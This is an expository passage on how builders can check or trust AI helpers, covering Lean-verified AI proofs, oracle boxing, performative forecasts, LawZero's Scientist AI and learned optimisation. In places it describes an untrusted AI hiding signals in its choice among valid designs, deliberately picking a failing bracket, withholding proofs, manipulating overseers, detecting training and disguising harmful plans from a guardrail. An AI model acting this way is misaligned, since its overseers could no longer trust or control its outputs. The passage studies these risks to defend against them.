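In 2026 AI systems moved on to research questions, where an ordinary-language proof is much harder to judge. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten problems from a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The startup Axiom combines readable proofs with Lean versions. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports a claim by Axiom's founding mathematician, Ken Ono, that its system had in some cases produced a complete, machine-verified proof of an open problem in roughly 24 hours.

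OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten results it announced in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each problem had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instance of "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

The release of 6 October was much larger and more mixed. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which it had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Lean code covers about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The rest depend on ordinary argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others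 used. OpenAI withdrew all three, none of which had Lean code, and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the manuscripts without Lean verification, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

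Lean code also doesn't guarantee a formal proof of a paper's main result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, counted 290 theorems in the release that came with code. He found that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. The code for the other 250 or so theorems at least states the main result, but Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet tested the release systematically.

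A written proof and its formal version can also differ when the formal version is sound. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a reader who trusted the paper because of the code would be relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

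The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

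1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proves.
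4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert export, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

Xataka reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes to check an AI proof too long for anyone to read. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers another AI proof correct although he does not fully understand it. That proof settles a conjecture about quantum computing that he had co-authored. In both cases people rely on an answer without understanding how the system found it or why it works, and the builder would have to do the same with its helpers.

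### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered how little an untrusted AI could output and still be useful in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on a website for explanations of mathematics and AI safety. Alice wants to build an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Bob assumes that its makers may have got its goals wrong and that it is far more intelligent than they are. Alice adds one restriction after another:

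1. She begins with an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Bob replies that this is only as safe as her ability to give it a stable goal of doing nothing else.
2. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in its transistors, which the AI might learn to manipulate.
3. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and keeps it ignorant of its hardware. It could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. If she hides the existence of people as well, it may deduce a great deal from its own code.
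4. She limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, so that a delay can't carry a message. With those few bits she would ask which of two policies offers the world a better way out of the danger from AI. Bob thinks a hostile AI could coordinate with future hostile AIs even without contact, and would name whichever policy suited them.
5. Finally, she picks a theorem in advance. The AI outputs a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics, and a verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier.

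Bob agrees that the last design might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. They spend most of their time thinking of theorems, so such a box would put them perhaps a month ahead. Alice then proposes that the AI suggest theorems too, for instance as part of a framework for designing AI. Bob objects that this would again give the AI a rich channel for influencing what people build.

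A comment below the dialogue notes that even in the final design, the AI can cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. It could prove theorems that help one line of research and withhold proofs that would help another, and the builder would see only a 0. The commenter also considers the box equivalent to a good SAT solver. Checking a proof is a simple computation, so whether a theorem has a proof below a given length can be written as a formula for a SAT solver.

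Bob's claim of uselessness depends on Alice's goal of protecting the world from dangerous AI. A builder that runs a factory needs less and can often state in advance what it wants to prove, such as that a control program will never open two particular valves at once. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's own view that the methods of the Riemann proof should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI.

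### What a choice among valid answers can carry

Builders usually want to use the solution itself, so a 0 or a 1 isn't enough. Suppose a builder needs a bracket that can carry an electric motor without bending permanently, sags by no more than 1 millimetre under the motor's weight, fits the existing bolt holes and weighs less than 2 kilograms. If 40 designs meet this specification, the specification leaves the choice among them to the solver. Picking one of 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, slightly more than the answers to five yes-or-no questions. Across 100 parts with 40 valid designs each, the solver controls about 532 bits, enough to spell out a 66-character message.

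If a solver has no preference among the answers that would pass the check, its choice depends only on the order of its search. A solver with goals could use that choice to favour a supplier or leave a signal for another system, and every part would still pass inspection.

The builder can limit the solver's choice of design. It could ask for the lightest valid bracket, which will usually be unique, but proving that no lighter one exists may take far more computation than finding the bracket, as it did with the Swedish route. A method that needs less computation is to write each design as a string of binary digits and require that randomly chosen sets of those digits contain an even number of ones. Each condition excludes about half of the designs, so five conditions leave 40/32, or 1.25 designs on average, and the solver has to find one that remains. The solver can still report that none remain,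 in which case the builder can draw new conditions and ask again.

### The specification gap

The builder gets a bracket that passes every test, bolts the motor to it and switches it on. A weight on a light, springy support bounces at a natural frequency of (1/2π)√(g/d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and d is the sag in metres. For a sag of 1 millimetre, this is about 15.8 bounces per second. The motor runs at 950 revolutions per minute, or about 15.8 per second, so any slight imbalance in it pushes the bracket in time with the bounce, and the shaking builds until the metal cracks.

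The solver made no mistake, because the specification did not mention vibration. The *specification gap* is the difference between what somebody formally asked for and what they wanted. Checking the answer can't close this gap, because the check tests only what the specification contains. The builder could add a rule about vibration, but the specification might still omit rust or the room a fitter needs to use a spanner.

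Asking for the lightest bracket would have made things worse. Lighter brackets tend to be less stiff, so the lightest valid one would probably sag by the full millimetre the builder allowed. A search for an extreme often ends at the edge of what the specification permits, where omissions from the specification do the most damage.

The solver's goals matter again here. If 4 of the 40 valid brackets resonate with the motor, a solver whose search order is unrelated to vibration will pick one of them about 10 per cent of the time. A solver with the goal of making the factory fail can pick a resonating bracket every time. Checking makes premise 2 almost unnecessary for properties the specification covers, but the builder still needs it for properties the specification leaves out.

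Mathematics also has specification gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory, part of a prize problem about the mathematics behind particle physics. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the Lean code establishes a weak form of existence that the official problem description explicitly excludes. Lean could not detect this because its kernel only checks a proof against the formal statement supplied with it. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had independently vetted its statement. Engineers will seldom have a ready-made statement of everything a new part, such as a bracket, must do.

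### Which of the builder's problems have checkable answers

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recommend developing reliable helpers in mathematical software, and suggest combining programs that calculate with programs that prove theorems. They also warn that a more general AI could give answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry out intricate plans unnoticed. The builder therefore has to know in advance which questions have answers that can be checked.

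| The builder's problem | Can it check the answer? |
|---|---|
| Find a timetable, layout or part that meets stated constraints | Yes, by testing each constraint |
| Factorise a number or solve an integral | Yes, by multiplying or differentiating |
| Prove a theorem that the builder has already stated | Yes, with a kernel |
| Write a program that meets a formal specification | Yes, if the helper also supplies a formal proof |
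| Find the cheapest design, or show that no design works | Only with a proof, which may be enormous |
| Make a program faster, or raise an AI system's test score | It can measure the speed or score, but not behaviour outside the tests |
| Forecast a single event | Only afterwards |
| Decide which theorems to prove or what a specification should include | No |
| Judge a plan that depends on how people or other AIs will react | No, except by trying it |
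| Establish that a successor shares the builder's goals | No known method |

The builder could therefore use helpers whose answers can be checked to make a successor that scores higher on every test the builder can devise, and still have no way to check the successor's goals.

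## Predictors whose answers must be trusted

Suppose a builder wants to put a factory beside a river and needs to know how likely the river is to flood the site within ten years. It asks a *predictor*, a system that outputs probabilities for statements or events, and gets the answer 0.04. The builder can't check that number today. In ten years it will know whether the site flooded, but even a flood wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a probability of 4 per cent sometimes happen. Premise 3 needs a different defence for answers like this. The builder has to trust the predictor based on its training and record.

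### How training scores a forecast

Developers usually train a predictor on questions with known answers. They compare each forecast with what happened and adjust the predictor's parameters to reduce a penalty. A common penalty is the *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

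If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.76, and a forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.69. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if, as here, the honest forecast gets the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use the same loss to train large language models to predict the next piece of text.

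A good average score can hide bad answers to rare questions. Suppose one question in a thousand is about a failure of the builder's power supply, and on those questions the true probability is 0.5 but the predictor outputs 0.01. Its average loss over all questions rises by only about 0.0016. The builder would probably not notice, although these may be the answers it most needs.

New questions can also differ from the old ones. A predictor that learned from fifty years of river levels may do badly once somebody builds a dam upstream. Some predictions can never be checked. If the builder asks how a factory on the hill would do and then builds by the river, nobody will find out whether the answer about the hill was right. A predictor with a hidden goal could forecast honestly on every test and distort an answer only when doing so serves the goal.

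### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Honest forecasts score best under a proper scoring rule only if they don't affect the events they predict. John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, and most later work keeps it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). A builder that acts on the forecasts breaks the condition.

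Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's forecast of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, most customers stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.99.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
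| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both accurate, because each matches the probability of a run once the newspaper has published that forecast. But the outcome is more certain after a forecast of 0.99, so its expected loss is less than a third as large. Training that rewards realised accuracy therefore favours the forecast that ruins the bank, even if nobody gave the predictor a goal of harming banks.

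The best-scoring forecast may not be accurate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the probability of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the forecast is accurate only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the log loss, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.97, but that forecast makes the probability of a run only about 0.94. Exaggerating improves the score because it pushes the outcome closer to certainty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate when forecasts influence events in a smooth but otherwise arbitrary way. In their simulations, which used a different proper rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that no such rules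 exist for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

Much depends on how the developers use the outcomes. Suppose they repeatedly retrain the predictor on the latest results, as if its forecast had not affected them. If it starts by giving a run a probability of 0.3, runs happen 5 per cent of the time, so its forecast moves to 0.05 and stays there. If it starts at 0.6, its forecast moves to 0.99 and stays there. This method doesn't favour causing a run, but it doesn't prevent one either, because the final forecast depends on the initial one.

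### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to reward a predictor only for answers that nobody reads. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. The builder asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle outputs its answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it. The device might do so once in every hundred questions.
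3. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
4. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the builder switches the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then reads the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain anything by influencing readers. Its best answer is an honest forecast of what happens if nobody sees the forecast. If the bank has a 5 per cent chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle's best answer is 0.05, and publishing that answer doesn't change the chance of a run when nothing is printed.

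The bank is a lucky case. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast affected a company's sales, so its profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers, but its published forecasts remained about 23 per cent too low for every profitable company. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate for this company, since it would have produced a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

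The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs a hundred questions, on average, for each one it learns from. The builder must also go without the erased answers. Asking a second oracle for them doesn't work, because the first would then do best by predicting a world in which somebody reads the second one's answer. The automatic system must also be able to judge the result. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even after the device has erased the answer.

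For warnings, though, the builder wants a forecast of what would happen without the forecast. If it asks what will go wrong at the factory, it hopes to use the answer to prevent the problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers. The oracle's forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world without its answers.

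Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design for questions that the builder can settle only by acting on the answer. The oracle picks from a short list of answers that the builder considers harmless. To find the most promising of twenty research projects, for example, the builder could fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to the difference in results. This works well only if announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Announcing that a share is likely to rise, for instance, may cause it to rise.

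### Agents inside a predictor

To forecast a world that contains agents, a predictor has to model them, and its predictions can serve their aims even if it doesn't share them. For example, a builder might ask for the likely text of a battery design from 2040. If the predictor predicts that AI systems that want to sabotage factories will be writing such designs by then, the most likely text may be a sabotaged design.

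The builder can reduce this danger by asking whether a statement is true instead of what somebody will write. But a stranger problem could affect those answers too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* A *prior* is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing any data. The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, covers every computer program that might have produced the data. A program L bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. An ideal predictor would discard the programs that contradict the data so far and forecast with the rest.

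Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Christiano argues that these beings could infer that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then place a copy of such a reasoner's data in their own universe, where a short program would read it. The copy would match the real data for years, then differ when a false forecast would serve their aims.

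The honest program could get less weight than its rival, even though it doesn't need the scheming beings, because it must specify where in our universe the data come from. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 1,000 bits for the laws of physics and 300 bits to locate the builder's sensors. The rival program might need 1,000 bits for its own universe, 50 bits for a conspicuous place in it, and 200 bits to pick out the builder's data among all the copies there. The beings save bits because they copy only data that matter to somebody's decisions. The rival then needs 1,250 bits in total and the honest program 1,300, so the rival gets 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times the weight.

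One reply is that the honest program can take the same shortcut. Instead of giving coordinates for the sensors, it can specify "data on which an important decision depends", which may save as many bits as the beings do. The result then depends on program lengths that nobody can estimate. Another reply is that no real predictor can run programs that simulate universes, and a prior that penalises long running times would give them very little weight. However, a predictor might reason about such beings without simulating them in detail. A third reply is that lying reduces the rival program's weight. If it gives a probability of 0.001 to something that then happens, its weight falls by a factor of a thousand. That would discourage a long series of lies, but one lie might be enough to change an important decision.

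Christiano's argument is about an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, and it gives little reason to suspect any particular neural network. It matters more for a developer like LawZero, which treats an ideal reasoner as the target of training.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for a trustworthy predictor is the Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Its central component takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. A language model given the same sentence would instead output probabilities for the words that might come next.

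LawZero wants to start by changing the training data, a step it calls *contextualisation*. Software would sort every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems would count as facts. Everything else would become a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the data would record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is true even though his claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, whereas a Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make it.

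The predictor must then infer whether each claim is true. Suppose a bearing has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and an engineer has a 90 per cent chance of calling it faulty if it is and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If three engineers independently call it faulty, the probability of a fault rises to 75 per cent. If the second and third merely copied the first, it is only 25 per cent. The predictor needs information about where each claim came from to tell these cases apart.

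*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for subjects in which the data contain few established facts. When someone makes a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why that person made it. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor factual explanations because a single fact, such as one about a chemical, can explain what hundreds of chemists wrote. The paper presents this expectation as an assumption that researchers should test.

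### Training without feedback from consequences

LawZero's second ingredient is *consequence invariance*. Training may reward the predictor for fitting a fixed dataset, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Developers also can't release ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that would also select for versions that influence outcomes. They may record the observed effects of an answer only as data for a new training run.

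Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. They consider rearrangements of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat the rearranged versions alike. In their example, a counter moves up or down a number line one step at a time. A public forecast influences each step, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to +10, but it would have to forecast a step up with a probability above 0.5 from both +3 and −3.

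The number line is symmetric about 0, so an invariant predictor must give mirrored forecasts. If it gives 0.6 for a step up at +3, it must give 0.4 for a step up at −3. It therefore can't pull the counter towards +10 from both sides of 0. It could still pull the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express.

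A predictor that receives no feedback about its influence can still estimate that influence. Its developers would ask it how probable an event would be if it gave a particular answer. For the bank, it should estimate 0.05 if it gave the answer 0.05, and 0.99 if it gave the answer 0.99. Ordinary software, which LawZero calls the *scaffold*, then chooses among the accurate answers by a rule that people can inspect. If the rule is, for example, to prefer the answer with the least expected harm, the scaffold would publish 0.05.

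Some questions have no accurate public answer. Suppose a dam operator opens the gates whenever the public forecast puts the probability of a flood at 0.5 or more, and opening them cuts that probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Every public forecast is then wrong by at least 0.4. The scaffold can look for the forecast with the smallest error, but the builder would learn more from the two conditional probabilities, one with the gates open and one with them closed. Those are useful only if the predictor estimates them correctly, and Fornasiere and colleagues call correct estimation an open problem.

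### A generator and a neutral estimator

A system that only outputs probabilities can't propose hypotheses or write proofs. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore pair the predictor, or *estimator*, with a *generator* that proposes explanations and arguments, which Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer. For a question about a failing pump, the generator might suggest a worn seal, then a blocked pipe. The estimator assigns a probability to each suggestion and to failure given that suggestion, and the system averages over the suggestions.

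Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them fairly. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. But the estimator is harder to trust than a verifier such as Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules that people can read and reimplement. The estimator is a trained network, and the builder still has to establish that it judges fairly.

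The same estimator also acts as a guardrail. LawZero imagines a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the probability at 55 per cent. Before releasing this number, the scaffold uses the estimator to calculate how likely the release is to cause harm, and how likely the same harm would be if the system gave no answer. If releasing the number would bring the probability of harm to 30 per cent, the system outputs "noprediction" instead.

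### What the safety case proves

In the 2026 safety case, training aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior satisfies their definition of consequence invariance. But real training stops before it reaches the posterior, and the resulting predictor might be dangerous.

They call a predictor dangerous if using its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. The comparison is with a system that never answers. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent is a rise of 1. The proof groups predictors into bands with similar training loss and uses two numbers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is the most by which training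 can multiply that share. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the limit is 1, so the builder learns nothing from it.

The proof is short, so the case depends on whether R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues have measured neither, but they argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. For example, if a plot works only when the guardrail misses 50 separate hazards, and random errors would hide each one a tenth of the time, the chance of missing them all is 1 in 10^50. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training signal points towards the harm.

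The figure of 1 in 10^50 also depends on the errors being independent. One learned habit, such as underrating any danger from a certain supplier, could hide all 50 hazards at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with such a habit should still be rare among predictors with the same loss, unless training favours it. Their reply therefore depends mostly on C, for which their argument is less precise.

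The case also assumes that the prior and data are neutral, and that a guarded system using the exact posterior would be safe. Because of this last assumption, the theorem doesn't address Christiano's worry. Bengio and colleagues count it as an error if a predictor gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the posterior does. But if the posterior itself gives that agent too much weight, a perfectly trained predictor will too. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that support complicated harm to occupy little of a broad prior, but they don't prove it. They suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, and Christiano's argument depends on that preference.

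LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case on 2 July, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports a narrower claim about hidden goals in a single predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries or groups of predictors that interact.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that people can still make the predictor part of an agent. Without any change to the predictor, a program could list a thousand possible actions, query the predictor for each one's chance of achieving a goal, carry out the best one and repeat. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described building an agent from such queries as the next stage of LawZero's research. A builder that already has goals would use the predictor this way, supplying the goal and choosing the actions itself.

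### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero has published a design and a theoretical safety case, and it is still building the system. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The safety case proposes experiments but reports no results from them. It lists requirements for the contextualising software but gives no algorithm, and it doesn't settle on a training objective.

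In one set of LawZero's experiments on existing language models, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed a chosen sentence, then asked which sentence it was. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to recognise that it is in training. This is a reason to worry about tests of present-day models, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

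A cheaper test would be to retrain an existing language model on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues think this could show whether the method improves safety and accuracy. It would not test the safety case itself, in which the predictor starts from random parameters, because the language model has already learned from uncontextualised human text.

### Objections and replies

A predictor that ignores its own influence will be wrong about a world where people act on its forecasts. It may be slightly wrong even if nobody reads them, since its chips use electricity and its engineers would otherwise be doing something else. This is a fair objection to the counterfactual oracle, whose published profit forecasts were about 23 per cent too low. LawZero's newer design avoids the problem in principle by estimating the effects of each possible answer. The difficulty then lies in making those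 conditional estimates accurate, and many of them can't be checked against an outcome because the scaffold publishes only one answer.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that nobody can learn causes without acting. If factories with more alarms have more fires, the alarms might cause the fires, or owners might fit more alarms where fires are likely. Installing alarms at random would show which explanation is right, but a Scientist AI does no experiments. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, so a predictor can learn a lot from their words. The critic answered that such a predictor would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

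The builder can instead run the experiment itself and add the result to the next dataset. Until then, if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI should average their forecasts. This answers the objection about what a predictor can know, but it doesn't show that a predictor waiting for others to do experiments will learn as fast as an agent that chooses its own.

The same critic worries that even a system that works, when asked how to cure cancer, might output a plan whose third step is to build an AI agent that cures cancer. LawZero's guardrail should block the plan if it judges the agent dangerous. A cautious builder would also recognise a successor in the plan, but might miss one described as a scheduling program.

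A guardrail can also be less capable than the agent it monitors, and the agent may then disguise a harmful plan. LawZero responds that an honest predictor should be uncertain about a plan it can't follow, and that the scaffold should block actions when the estimated risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other, partly independent controls, so that a single bad estimate doesn't determine whether an action is allowed. Neither measure helps much if the plan looks ordinary, because nothing then makes the guardrail uncertain.

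Another objection is that an early version of a predictor could pass information to its successors, because its answers change the world and those changes enter later training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that no training run rewards a predictor for influencing future data, and that the predictor keeps no memory between questions. These conditions remove the incentive to pass information this way, but do not make it impossible.

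Finally, a predictor's answers might omit something it has learned. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by making it reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. If it predicts a fire but gives every possible cause a low probability, training penalises the mismatch. They concede that the network could still encode information that it never expresses in words, and that a hidden goal-seeking process could produce mostly coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

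## How goals could enter a helper or its answers

A builder who tries to make a helper with no goals about the world may still fail. Training may give the helper a *learned goal*, one that nobody specified. Even without one, the helper may return a plan that creates an agent once somebody carries it out. Careful training can reduce the risk of learned goals but doesn't prevent dangerous plans, so the builder also has to limit what they ask the helper for.

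### Why training might produce a goal

Designers shape a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't look for ways to do so. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use this example to distinguish the purpose that people design or train a system for from a goal that the system itself pursues. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it contains.

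A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network parameters that score well. The network it finds usually isn't an optimiser itself, but if searching helps with the task, training may find a network that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may then misgeneralise. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot tries to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. This makes it clean floors well, but could also lead it to vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

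They also give a simple model of when a network will learn to search. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies, or ways of acting, still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on a task with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend them on fixed responses, which divides the effort among the N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets a total of

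(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of internal search takes 100 bits to build. With 10 situations, fixed responses get 1,000 bits each, while a network that relies entirely on internal search gets 100 bits in each situation. With 1,000 situations, fixed responses get 10 bits each, and internal search still provides 100. Search provides more bits per situation whenever there are more than 100 situations.

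Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They also discuss several other features of tasks and training that could matter:

| Feature | Effect on the chance of learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure for a short program | Raises it | A method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of turns through one long maze |
| Memory between steps | Raises it | A search has more time to finish |
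| A need to predict people | Raises it | A system that can reason about other people's planning can reuse the same machinery to plan |
| A penalty for computing time | Lowers it | Ready-made responses are quicker |
| Search supplied by the programmers | Lowers it | Training has less to gain from discovering its own |

If the network learns to search despite the penalty for computing time, that penalty favours a crude objective that is quick to evaluate over the one the developers wanted.

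Hubinger and colleagues advise keeping training tasks restricted to avoid mesa-optimisers, and they suggest Drexler's services as a way to do this. But a builder wants helpers mainly for problems it hasn't solved before. A theorem prover that practises on a million different problems has a varied task, even if none of the problems involves people. If Hubinger and colleagues' argument is right, many useful helpers will therefore learn to search, but the argument gives no basis for predicting what they will search for. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that the conditions for producing them were very poorly understood.

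### Networks that learned to plan

Researchers have since found planning inside narrow networks that nobody programmed to plan. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. Given one position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

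The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the network preferred a different move. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into the original. If the output changed a lot, the activity on that square mattered.

The square where the player's following move would land mattered unusually often. Copying in that square's activity from the altered puzzle, in one layer, reduced the odds of the correct move by an average amount that would lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move would land, the most influential square in each puzzle would have lowered it only to about 37 per cent. A simple program could also read the player's following move from the network's activity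 with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play.

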